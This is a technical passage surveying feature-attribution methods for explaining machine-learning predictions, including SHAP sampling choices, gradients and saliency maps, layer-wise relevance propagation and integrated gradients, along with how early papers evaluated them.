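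Lundberg and Lee called the resulting attributions SHAP values, for "Shapley additive explanations", and the regression Kernel SHAP. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) describes the procedure in more detail than the original paper, partly from correspondence with Lundberg. In practice, Kernel SHAP samples subsets with probabilities proportional to their weights, adds the empty and full subsets with a very large weight, such as a million, and solves for all the attributions at once. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm estimates each attribution separately, and Lundberg and Lee found that it needed more predictions to reach a similar accuracy.

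SHAP and LIME can differ even when both work as intended, because they compare the prediction with different averages. Aas and her colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a driver's risk of crashing. Shapley values explain why a driver's predicted risk differs from the average for all licensed drivers, whereas LIME explains why it differs from the average for similar drivers. All young drivers might have a high predicted risk. In that case, a 19-year-old's age could have a large Shapley value but a small weight in LIME, provided that the similar drivers are also young.

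### Independent or conditional sampling

Lundberg and Lee defined the prediction with some features missing as the model's average output *given* the known ones. Finding that average requires the distribution of the missing features conditional on the known ones, which is seldom available. They therefore assumed that the features were independent and took the missing values from training instances, whatever the known values were. The definition and the approximation lead to two different methods:

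- *Independent sampling* ignores the known features when it draws the missing ones. Papers also call it marginal or interventional.
- *Conditional sampling* draws only values that fit the known features. Papers also call it observational.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example where the results differ. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. In the data, both inputs are 0 half of the time and both are 1 the other half. The instance is (1, 1).

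| | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average output, nothing known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average output, x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Average output, x₂ known | 1/2 | 1 |
| Output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution to x₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Attribution to x₂ | 0 | 1/4 |

The columns differ only in the third row. Conditional sampling gives x₂ half of the credit, because if x₂ is 1, then x₁ is also 1 and the output is known exactly. Independent sampling gives x₂ no credit, because the model never uses it. The dummy axiom holds in both columns because it applies to the averages in the table rather than to the model, and x₂ changes those averages under conditional sampling.

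Janzing and his colleagues considered the conditional answer a mistake. They argued that an explanation concerns a technical system whose inputs cause its output. A bank employee can change the age entered into a model without changing the applicant's real age or the other entries on the form. In causal inference, setting an input this way is called an *intervention*, and it breaks the input's statistical ties to the other inputs. Independent sampling computes the average output after such an intervention. They therefore concluded that Lundberg and Lee's software was right and the definition it was supposed to approximate was wrong, and they warned against "improving" the software to match the definition.

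Aas and her colleagues had set out to do that earlier the same year. They argued that features in real data are rarely independent and that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They extended Kernel SHAP with several ways of estimating the conditional distribution, for example by giving more weight to training instances with similar values for the known features.

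Each group's experiments favoured its own method, but each group had chosen a standard of comparison that suited that method. Aas and her colleagues measured errors against Shapley values computed from the true conditional distribution, which independent sampling does not try to estimate. Janzing's group used linear models and took the correct attribution to be the feature's coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average. Independent sampling gives this number for a linear model, apart from sampling error. The experiments therefore show how much the two quantities can differ, but not which of them a user should want.

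Independent sampling runs the model on inputs that may never occur, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the example. This is the strongest reason to avoid it, and also applies to the 2008 method. Inputs like these help to show which feature the model uses, but a developer could change the model's output for them alone and so alter the attributions without affecting any real prediction. *shapr* (2025), the paper on a software package for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output for such inputs has little practical relevance.

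Conditional sampling requires a model of how the features depend on one another, and errors in that model carry over into the explanation. Researchers also disagree about whether a feature that the classifier ignores should receive credit. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), some auditors look for the indirect influence of such features. Finding it could reveal, for instance, that a lending model's decisions follow ethnicity through postcodes. Others find it paradoxical to credit an input that has no effect on the output. The paper identifies serious problems with both kinds of sampling.

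Two of Janzing's co-authors, Minorics and Blöbaum, later moved partly towards the opposing view. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), which they wrote with Muhammad Faaiz Taufiq, keeps the intervention but excludes inputs that lie far from the data. A separate classifier can decide which inputs are close enough, and *RelShap* (2026) notes that the explanations may then depend on how good that classifier is.

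### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers disagree about whether the independent or the conditional version is standard. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, write that independent sampling has become dominant and that Lundberg came to recommend it for its causal interpretation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. Whitehouse and colleagues are right about software, because the most widely used packages sample independently, and a user who keeps the default settings will usually get that version.

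More authors now treat the conditional and independent versions as answers to different questions, as Chen and colleagues did in 2020. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, prefers conditional sampling for finding which features carry information about the prediction, but accepts independent sampling for studying the effect of changing an input. He calls the choice "not a settled matter". Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions give the same values only when the features are independent.

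Sometimes only an explanation based on the data is available, because people have a model's predictions but cannot run the model to see what it would do with an altered input. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions for people in this situation.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) raised a more general objection, which applies to SHAP whichever question it is meant to answer. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be, meaning that the models consistent with the explanation form a less complex set than those consistent with the prediction alone. If the model could be any decision tree, SHAP attributions fail this test, because trees that share attributions for one instance can still differ too much elsewhere. The attributions become informative if the user also knows that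 the tree is shallow.

For people who use the explanations at work, the choice of sampling may affect their confidence more than their decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed Shapley values to 37 reviewers, including professional fraud analysts, and collected 3,735 case reviews. They compared eight ways of filling in missing features, and none reliably made the reviewers more accurate than having no explanation. However, the odds that a reviewer reported higher confidence were about 1.6 times as high with conditional sampling as with no explanation, and 1.1 times as high with independent sampling.

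## Gradients and relevance passed back through a network, 2009 to 2017

Removing features takes many predictions and a replacement value for each missing feature. Gradients avoid both by measuring how fast the prediction changes as each feature's value changes. In a neural network, a single backward pass computes this rate for every feature. But a feature's rate of change differs from its contribution to the prediction, and several later methods tried to recover contributions from the same kind of backward pass.

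### The gradient as an explanation

Baehrens and colleagues defined the *explanation vector* of an instance x₀ as the gradient of the class probability at that point. If a two-class model gives the positive class a probability of p(x), the vector is

$$\eta(x_0)=\left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_1},\dots,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_n}\right)\Bigg|_{x=x_0}$$

For example, an entry of 0.02 for age means that one more year would raise the probability by about two percentage points. Together, the entries give the direction in which the probability rises fastest. With more than two classes, Baehrens and colleagues differentiate the probability that the instance does not belong to the predicted class, so a positive entry means that increasing the feature makes the predicted class less likely.

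One example used a classifier that separates handwritten 2s from 8s. Drawn as an image, the explanation vector of a 2 shows which strokes to add and which to erase to turn it into an 8. Taking equal steps along the vector produced a series of artificial digits. This turned some 2s into 8s, but some 8s never became 2s, probably because they lay deep inside the cluster of 8s.

### Imitating a classifier that gives only labels

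The gradient is easy to compute for a Gaussian process classifier, the kind used in the mutagenicity experiment, because its probability has a known derivative. Many other classifiers return only a label, which has no useful derivative because it stays constant until it switches. Support vector machines compute a score, but its derivative can be misleading. With a common choice of kernel, the score falls back towards zero outside the training data. If a point lies on the far side of the positive cluster from the negative one, the derivative therefore points towards the negative cluster, as though moving that way would make the point more positive.

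Baehrens and colleagues' solution was to imitate the classifier with a smooth one and differentiate that. The imitation is a *Parzen window* estimate, in which every training point votes for the label that the original classifier g gave it, and nearby points count for more:

$$\hat p(c\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,g(x_i)=c}k_\sigma(x-x_i)}{\sum_i k_\sigma(x-x_i)},\qquad k_\sigma(z)\propto e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

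They chose the width σ that made the imitation disagree with the classifier g on the fewest test points. For the digits, the two disagreed on 2% of the test set. The classifier can label as many new points as needed to train the imitation.

The explanation then depends only on the labels, so two classifiers that agree on every label receive identical explanations, even if they work in different ways. More than one width may also match the labels equally well. With two training points, one at −1 with label 0 and one at 1 with label 1, every width gives the same labels, but the slope of the estimated probability at x = 1 is 0.003 for σ = 0.5, 0.21 for σ = 1 and 0.12 for σ = 2.

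In an example from Baehrens and colleagues, the width that best matched a support vector machine gave explanation vectors of zero everywhere except near the class boundaries. The zeros are accurate, since the label does not change away from the boundaries. They considered a larger width more useful because the vectors inside each region then pointed towards the other class. An even larger width made some vectors point the wrong way.

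### Where the gradient fails

The gradient can be zero where the classifier is most certain. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters in a row, with the middle one belonging to a different class from the outer two. Only horizontal position determines the class. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at that cluster's centre, so every entry of the explanation vector is zero there, including the one for horizontal position.

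Their remedy uses second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes. Suppose that the probability of leaving the middle class is 1 − exp(−x₁²), where x₁ is the horizontal position. At x₁ = 0 the slope is zero, but the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) has a 2 for x₁ and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue points along x₁, the relevant feature. It doesn't show which way to move along that axis, because moving left and moving right both lead out of the class. The remedy also fails in regions where the probability is completely flat, because the second derivatives are zero there too.

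The gradient can also point the wrong way far from the training data. A Gaussian process classifier returns to a probability of 0.5 when it has no data nearby. At the outer edge of a negative region, the probability of the positive class therefore rises with distance from the data, so the explanation vector points away from all the data instead of towards the positive examples. These vectors are very short, so Baehrens and colleagues did not think they would affect a search for the most influential features. Drawing all the vectors at the same length makes the problem visible.

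### Saliency maps and deconvolution

The gradient became much more widely used with image networks. A convolutional network slides small learned filters over an image and passes the results through *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. After many such layers, the network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Training relies on backpropagation, which computes derivatives layer by layer from the output back, and the same algorithm can also compute derivatives with respect to the input pixels.

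Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, produced *saliency maps* by differentiating a class score with respect to the pixels of the input image. They reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. Close to a given image, a network behaves approximately like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. Their map therefore shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, taking the largest of the three colour channels. They used the class score instead of the probability, and explain elsewhere in the paper that a probability can also rise because the scores of other classes fall.

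A month earlier, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, had described another way to go back from a network to its input. They wanted to see what made individual neurons in the middle layers respond. Their *deconvolution* method starts from one neuron's output, sets all the others in its layer to zero, and repeats three steps for each layer below:

1. *Unpool*: put each value back where the maximum was, using positions recorded on the way up.
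2. *Rectify*: replace negative values with zero.
3. *Filter*: apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

The projections showed that one group of neurons was responding to grass in the background, although the image patches that produced the strongest responses seemed to have little in common.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that the unpooling and filtering steps are the same as in backpropagation, and that the methods differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation blocks the returning signal if the unit's input was negative on the way up, whereas deconvolution blocks it if the signal itself is negative. Guided backpropagation, introduced in 2014, applies both conditions:

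| Input on the way up | Returning signal | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Discarding negative signals can give a feature zero attribution even when it affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1, and increasing x₂ would lower it. The signal returning to x₂ is negative, so deconvolution and guided backpropagation give x₂ an attribution of zero, as they do for all other values of x₁ and x₂.

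Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, add that deconvolution uses the image only through the positions of the maxima recorded in the pooling layers, so without those layers the heatmap would no longer be specific to the image. They also point out that the heatmap's values have no fixed relation to the size of the class score.

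### Sensitivity and decomposition

The gradient of a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is the list of weights w for every instance, so it may not be the explanation a person wants for a particular prediction. A *decomposition* splits the output into parts that add up to it, and here the natural parts are the products wᵢxᵢ. Removing a feature by setting xᵢ to zero would lower the output by the same amount, wᵢxᵢ.

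*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Suppose she has put €50,000 into the first and €1,000 into the second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so her next euro should go into the second. The decomposition attributes €52,500 of her predicted capital to the first and €10,000 to the second, so most of it comes from the first. Both results are correct, although they rank the investments in opposite orders.

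For images, the gradient shows how changing each pixel would affect the score, but people looking at a heatmap usually want to know which pixels account for the current score. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a scooter in which the gradient is large over parts of the empty street. Drawing something like a motorbike there would raise the score, even though the empty street is not evidence of a scooter. A decomposition should mark the scooter that is already in the picture.

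Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the feature's value gives *gradient × input*, which is exactly wᵢxᵢ for a linear model. The output of a nonlinear model does not split so obviously into one term per feature. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, argue that the gradient at x has no direct relationship to the value f(x) and need not point towards the nearest point on the decision boundary. They considered a *Taylor decomposition* instead, which takes a point x₀ on the boundary, where f(x₀) = 0, and gives each feature its derivative at x₀ multiplied by the change in that feature from x₀ to x.

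A suitable x₀ is hard to find. For a neural network, the nearest boundary point may look identical to the original image, in which case the differences between them do not explain the prediction. A point on the line between the image and an image from another class may not resemble a natural image.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues' main proposal, *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), needs no second point. It treats the output as a quantity of *relevance* and shares it out among the neurons of the layer below, then the layer below that, until it reaches the features. The total should stay the same at every layer:

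$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_j R_j^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

This *conservation rule* does not determine how to share the relevance. Bach and colleagues give an example that satisfies it but assigns every feature the same sign as the output, so that no feature counts against a prediction. A further rule must specify how much relevance each neuron passes to each of its inputs.

Neuron j adds up the contributions zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ from its inputs and a constant called the bias, bⱼ, to get zⱼ, and then applies a function such as a ReLU. The basic rule gives each input a share of the neuron's relevance in proportion to its contribution, zᵢⱼ/zⱼ. If the bias is not zero, it keeps a share of bⱼ/zⱼ, and conservation holds only approximately. The shares also become enormous when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel and zⱼ is close to zero. The *epsilon rule* limits them by adding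 a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

This loses some relevance at every layer. The *alpha-beta rule* avoids the loss by sharing relevance separately among the positive contributions, with total zⱼ⁺, and the negative ones, with total zⱼ⁻:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}+\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

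A common choice is α = 2 and β = −1. (Some later papers reverse the sign of β and write α − β = 1.)

A network with three features and two hidden neurons is small enough to work out by hand:

$$f(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}(3x_1-4x_2+x_3)+10\,\operatorname{ReLU}(2x_1+2x_2-1.9x_3)$$

For the instance (2, 1, 3), the contributions to the first neuron are 6, −4 and 3, so its value is 5. The contributions to the second are 4, 2 and −5.7, so its value is 0.3, which the output weight turns into 3. The output is 8, and the two neurons have relevances of 5 and 3. Under the basic rule, x₁ receives 6/5 of the first neuron's relevance, which is 6, and 4/0.3 of the second's, which is 40. Applying each rule to this layer gives:

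| | Basic rule | ε = 1 | α = 2, β = −1 | α = 1, β = 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| x₁ | 46 | 14.23 | 10.67 | 5.33 |
| x₂ | 16 | 1.28 | −3 | 1 |
| x₃ | −54 | −10.65 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Total | 8 | 4.86 | 8 | 8 |

Three of the four columns add up to 8, but they differ in whether they show x₂ and x₃ as supporting or opposing the prediction. Conservation is therefore weak evidence that an attribution is right. Samek and colleagues noted in 2016 that α = 2 and β = −1 produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", which is evidence that the heatmaps are plausible, but not that they are faithful. Deletion tests, covered in a later section, provided a different kind of evidence for LRP.

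Bach and colleagues presented LRP as more general than gradient methods because it also works with functions that have no derivative. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) showed that on a network of ReLUs the basic rule gives exactly gradient × input, provided that the denominator includes the bias. Each neuron's value multiplies the relevance it receives from above and divides the relevance it passes down, so it cancels, leaving only the feature's value and the weights. In the example, the gradient at (2, 1, 3) is (23, 16, −18), and multiplying it by the instance gives 46, 16 and −54, the same as the first column.

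The equivalence depends on the activation function. Ancona and colleagues showed that the epsilon rule replaces the slope of each function with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are equal. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 for an input of zero, so the ratio becomes very large for inputs near zero, and they found that the rule failed to give meaningful attributions in this case.

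Other versions of LRP do not reduce to the gradient. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested LRP, deconvolution, guided backpropagation and several related methods, and found that their explanations did not depend on the parameters of the later layers. Those layers do much to determine the predicted class, so a heatmap that does not depend on them cannot fully explain why the network chose one class over another. For LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, part of the reason is that each backward step multiplies the relevance by non-negative numbers, and after enough such steps different starting points tend to lead to nearly the same pattern.

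*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) starts from a similar observation, that randomising a network's weights can change its decisions drastically while leaving these heatmaps almost identical. It proposes that the heatmaps show which input information the network used and should not be read as scores for the features.

### Integrated gradients

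Gradient × input also has the gradient's problem with flat regions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient × input attributes nothing to the only feature, although changing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The basic LRP rule also attributes nothing to the feature, because it assigns all the relevance to the bias in the output.

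*Integrated gradients* follows the output all the way from a chosen starting point, the *baseline* x′, to the instance x. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies by the distance that each feature has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the distance is 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so its average is 1/2 and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), which Sundararajan and colleagues call *completeness* and which is equivalent to the efficiency property of Shapley values.

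In practice, a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points along the line and averages the results. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′) shows whether there were enough points, but not whether the baseline was a good choice.

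The baseline supplies replacement values for all the features at once. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a score near zero, such as a black image or, for text, zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. The baseline should also contain no signal, which is true of both a black image and random noise. A low score doesn't guarantee this, because tiny, carefully designed changes to a photograph of a microscope could bring its score for "elephant" to zero, and attributions measured from that altered photograph could reflect the microscope.

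Any feature that equals its baseline value receives zero attribution, because it does not change between the baseline and the input. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore receive none, even if the network relies on a dark area. Gradient × input likewise assigns zero to any pixel whose value is zero. Bach and colleagues had encountered this problem with handwritten digits, where the blank space at the top of a 4 helps to distinguish it from a 9. They coded blank pixels as −1 instead of 0 so that the empty space could receive relevance.

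*DeepLIFT*, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2016, also compares an instance with a reference input, but needs only one backward pass. It records how much each neuron's value differs from its value for the reference input, and shares out these differences layer by layer. It also gives an attribution of 1 on the saturated function above. Ancona and colleagues found that it approximates integrated gradients well in most cases, but not in recurrent networks that multiply the values of neurons together.

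Sundararajan and colleagues objected that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Their small network from the discussion of deconvolution, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), always has the same output as ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). For the instance (3, 1) and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT matches these values for the first network but gives 2 and −1 for the second. LRP gives the same results as DeepLIFT if the bias's relevance is redistributed to the inputs. If the bias's relevance is not redistributed, LRP's basic rule is equivalent to gradient × input and gives 3 and −1 for both networks.

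*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that training may arrive at one set of weights or another by chance. The requirement suits explanations of how the output depends on the features, but it is less suitable if a faithful explanation has to reflect the steps of the computation, because the two networks take different steps.

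Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no experimental test they could think of showed whether a bad result came from the altered inputs, the model or the attribution method. Many paths lead from the baseline to the instance, and all of them satisfy completeness and implementation invariance, so these two axioms don't determine which path to use. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness from four other sets of axioms.

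Attributions can also be averaged over several paths. Shapley values with the same baseline average over every path that switches features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values. Suppose the model returns the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the instance is (1, 3). Along the straight line x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁. Shapley values attribute 1/2 to each feature, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. They chose the straight line partly because it needs far fewer evaluations of the network, and partly because switching features one at a time creates mixtures of the instance and the baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data. Points on the straight line can also be unlike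 the training data, although for a photograph and a black baseline they are only darker copies of the photograph.

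## How the first papers checked their explanations, 2008 to 2016

Researchers had been testing attribution methods by experiment for almost a decade when Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms in 2017. Some built data sets with a known rule and checked whether the attributions matched it. Others compared attributions with what chemists or doctors already knew, or measured whether people understood a model better after seeing the attributions. In many of these tests, the result depended on the model as well as the attribution method.

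### Data sets with a known rule

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko tested their 2008 method on five artificial data sets. One, called xor, uses the odd-or-even rule from the earlier example, with three features. In another, each relevant feature gives independent evidence about the class. In the other three, the class depends on which cluster, quadrant or chessboard square a point falls in. They trained five kinds of classifier: naive Bayes, a decision tree, nearest neighbours, a support vector machine and a neural network. Because they knew the rule behind each data set, they could work out the correct attribution for each instance and measure how far their method's attribution was from it.

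On every data set, the classifier best suited to the rule had the smallest distance. On xor, the distance was 0.01 for the decision tree but 0.39 for naive Bayes, because naive Bayes adds up separate evidence from each feature and cannot represent an odd-or-even rule. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko concluded that the explanations closely follow the models.

The results fit that conclusion, but a small distance does not always mean that an explanation is faithful to the model. The distance measures how far an attribution is from the rule in the data, which the model may not have learned. A method that ignored the classifier and always returned the rule would have a distance of zero everywhere, but it would explain naive Bayes on xor incorrectly. A faithful explanation of that model has to be far from the rule, so the distance of 0.39 supports the method.

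The distance is harder to interpret among accurate models. Three classifiers had the same accuracy on xor, 0.90, but their distances were 0.01, 0.09 and 0.10. Accuracy depends only on the predicted labels, whereas attributions depend on the probabilities behind them. The distance also combines two kinds of error. The two classifiers with larger distances may have learned the rule less evenly, in which case their attributions should differ from it, and the method may also have explained them less well.

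Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, give an example of data with no single correct attribution. The class is 1 if A₁ is above 0.5, A₂ is above 0.7 or A₃ is below 0.4. Features A₄ and A₅ are copies of A₁ and A₂. A neural network and a set of decision trees predicted the class equally well, but the attributions showed that the network used both features in each duplicated pair and the trees used only one. Comparing both attributions with a single "true" list would therefore mark at least one of them as wrong even though it described its model correctly.

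The xor data also do not test the main weakness of the 2008 method, which can miss features that are each enough to decide the class. By 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko had added a disjunction, which has such features, to the artificial data. But their 2010 paper used these data to compare sampled Shapley values with exact ones, which tests the calculation but not whether Shapley values are a good explanation.

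### Agreement with chemists and doctors

Baehrens and colleagues tested their gradient method on 6,512 chemical compounds with known results from the Ames test, a laboratory test for mutagenicity. They trained a classifier on 2,000 of the compounds and computed explanation vectors for the other 4,512. Given one mutagenic and one non-mutagenic compound, the classifier would assign a higher probability of mutagenicity to the mutagenic one about 84% of the time.

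Chemists had already published lists of toxicophores, substructures that tend to make molecules mutagenic, and detoxicophores, substructures that counteract them. The classifier's 142 features included ten toxicophores and five detoxicophores. Nine of the ten toxicophores had positive gradients, meaning that more of the substructure raised the predicted probability of mutagenicity, and all five detoxicophores had negative gradients.

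Baehrens and colleagues then asked whether someone without these lists could have discovered the substructures from the explanations. They ranked all 142 features by their average gradient. The toxicophores came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, except for aromatic nitrosamine, which ranked 81st. The five detoxicophores had a mean rank of 138, close to the 140 they would have had if they had filled the last five places.

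The exception was aromatic nitrosamine. Very few compounds in the data contained it, and too few of those were in the training set for the classifier to learn its effect. The attribution disagreed with the chemists because the classifier did, so it was faithful to the classifier. The gradients also come from an exact formula, so there was little doubt that they described the classifier's slope correctly. Their agreement with the chemists is mainly evidence that the classifier had learned real chemistry.

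Unlike average gradients, the steroid results test explanations of individual compounds. As chemists expected, epoxides had almost no effect on the predictions for steroids. Another toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine, also seemed to matter less in steroids than in other compounds, though the pattern was less clear. Baehrens and colleagues knew of no discussion of the nitrosamine pattern in the pharmaceutical literature. It could be a discovery or a classifier error, and existing expert knowledge cannot show which.

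There was much less evidence from doctors. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a data set from the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana, with 849 patients and 13 features, to predict whether breast cancer would recur. For one patient, the model predicted that it would not, mostly because few of her lymph nodes contained cancer. The only significant factor pointing towards recurrence was that these made up a large share of the nodes removed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko write in one sentence that oncologists found this type of explanation very useful, but they do not report how many oncologists saw the explanations or what they were asked. They measured only approximation errors and running times. Even a careful survey of oncologists would have measured whether the explanations were plausible and useful, not whether they were faithful to the model.

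### Testing LIME on models that are easy to read

"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, avoided part of this problem by taking the correct answer from the model instead of the data. It trained classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs. Two of the classifiers, a logistic regression and a decision tree, used at most ten words for any one review, and anyone could read those words directly from the model. Each explanation could contain up to ten words, and the test measured recall, the share of the words used by the model that appeared in the explanation.

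LIME's recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. The gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues did much worse, probably because it relies on a smooth approximation of the classifier, which is hard to fit with thousands of possible words. A "greedy" method, which repeatedly removed the most influential word until the prediction changed, did about as well as the gradient method on logistic regression and much worse on the decision tree. Changing one word often has no effect on a tree's prediction, the same weakness Štrumbelj and Kononenko had found in the 2008 method.

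The recall test is better evidence of faithfulness than the distances on artificial data, because the classifier's mistakes do not lower the explanation's score. But recall only measures which words appear, not the signs and sizes of their weights. It also does not penalise wrong words, so if the model used six words, an explanation that listed those six and four irrelevant ones would still have a recall of 100%. And the test only works for models simple enough to read, which least need a separate explanation method.

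To include more complex models, LIME's developers simulated users who distrusted a random quarter of the words. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it, and the simulated users had to judge this from the explanation alone. LIME did best for all four kinds of classifier. However, the test may favour methods like LIME that compute explanations by removing words, because it also defined the right answers by removing words.

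### Tests with people

In their 2014 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko reported a controlled experiment with 122 computer science students. Each student received seven examples with a model's predictions, tried to work out what the model was doing, and then predicted its output for four new cases. They had eight minutes and could use a pencil and paper. In a second round, they also received the attributions for the seven examples.

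There were two tasks. In one, the model predicted how many times a minute a cricket chirps from the cricket's length, the humidity and the temperature, and only the temperature mattered. In the other, it predicted the percentage of insects killed from the type and amount of insecticide and the temperature, and the temperature did not matter. Some students did the same task twice, and others switched tasks for the second round. Štrumbelj and Kononenko ranked the students' errors from smallest to largest:

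| Students | Task | Mean rank without attributions | Mean rank with attributions | p |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First-years, same task twice | Crickets | 36.00 | 20.00 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| First-years, same task twice | Insecticide | 29.50 | 26.50 | 0.00023 |
| First-years, switched tasks | Crickets | 30.75 | 21.25 | 0.0000064 |
| First-years, switched tasks | Insecticide | 28.25 | 23.75 | 0.015 |
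| Fourth-years, switched tasks | Crickets | 7.75 | 6.62 | 0.049 |
| Fourth-years, switched tasks | Insecticide | 8.30 | 5.70 | 0.012 |

Errors were smaller with attributions in all six comparisons. Students who did the same task twice could have improved just by spending longer on it. That can't explain the improvement among students who switched tasks, but they too had already practised once when they saw the attributions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko thought that learning from practice was unlikely in such short, simple tasks, but they had no group that did both rounds without attributions to test this.

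The cricket task also shows how the attributions could help. Length and humidity had attributions of zero in all seven examples, so students could ignore them. The number of chirps was always 112 plus the attribution to temperature. Since only one feature mattered, removing one feature at a time would have given the same numbers. The experiment therefore supports giving people accurate attributions, but not choosing Shapley values over this simpler method.

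In a more realistic test of LIME, people chose between two classifiers. The first was the newsgroup classifier that relied on words from message headers. The second was trained after many such misleading words had been removed from the data. The first was more accurate on held-out posts, 94.0% against 88.6%, so someone relying on that measure would have chosen it. But the second was more accurate on a new collection of web pages about Christianity and atheism, 69.0% against 57.3%. Workers recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, saw six-word explanations for six documents. Most of them chose the second classifier, and more did so with LIME's explanations than with those from the greedy method.

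In a follow-up, the workers marked words in the first classifier's explanations that they thought it should not use. The researchers removed those words, retrained the classifier and showed the new explanations to other workers. After three rounds, averaging 3.6 minutes each, the classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages. Accuracy on new data is an objective measure, but here it depended on the workers' judgement as well as the explanations. The workers knew that a word like "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but someone working on a less familiar subject might not know which words to remove.

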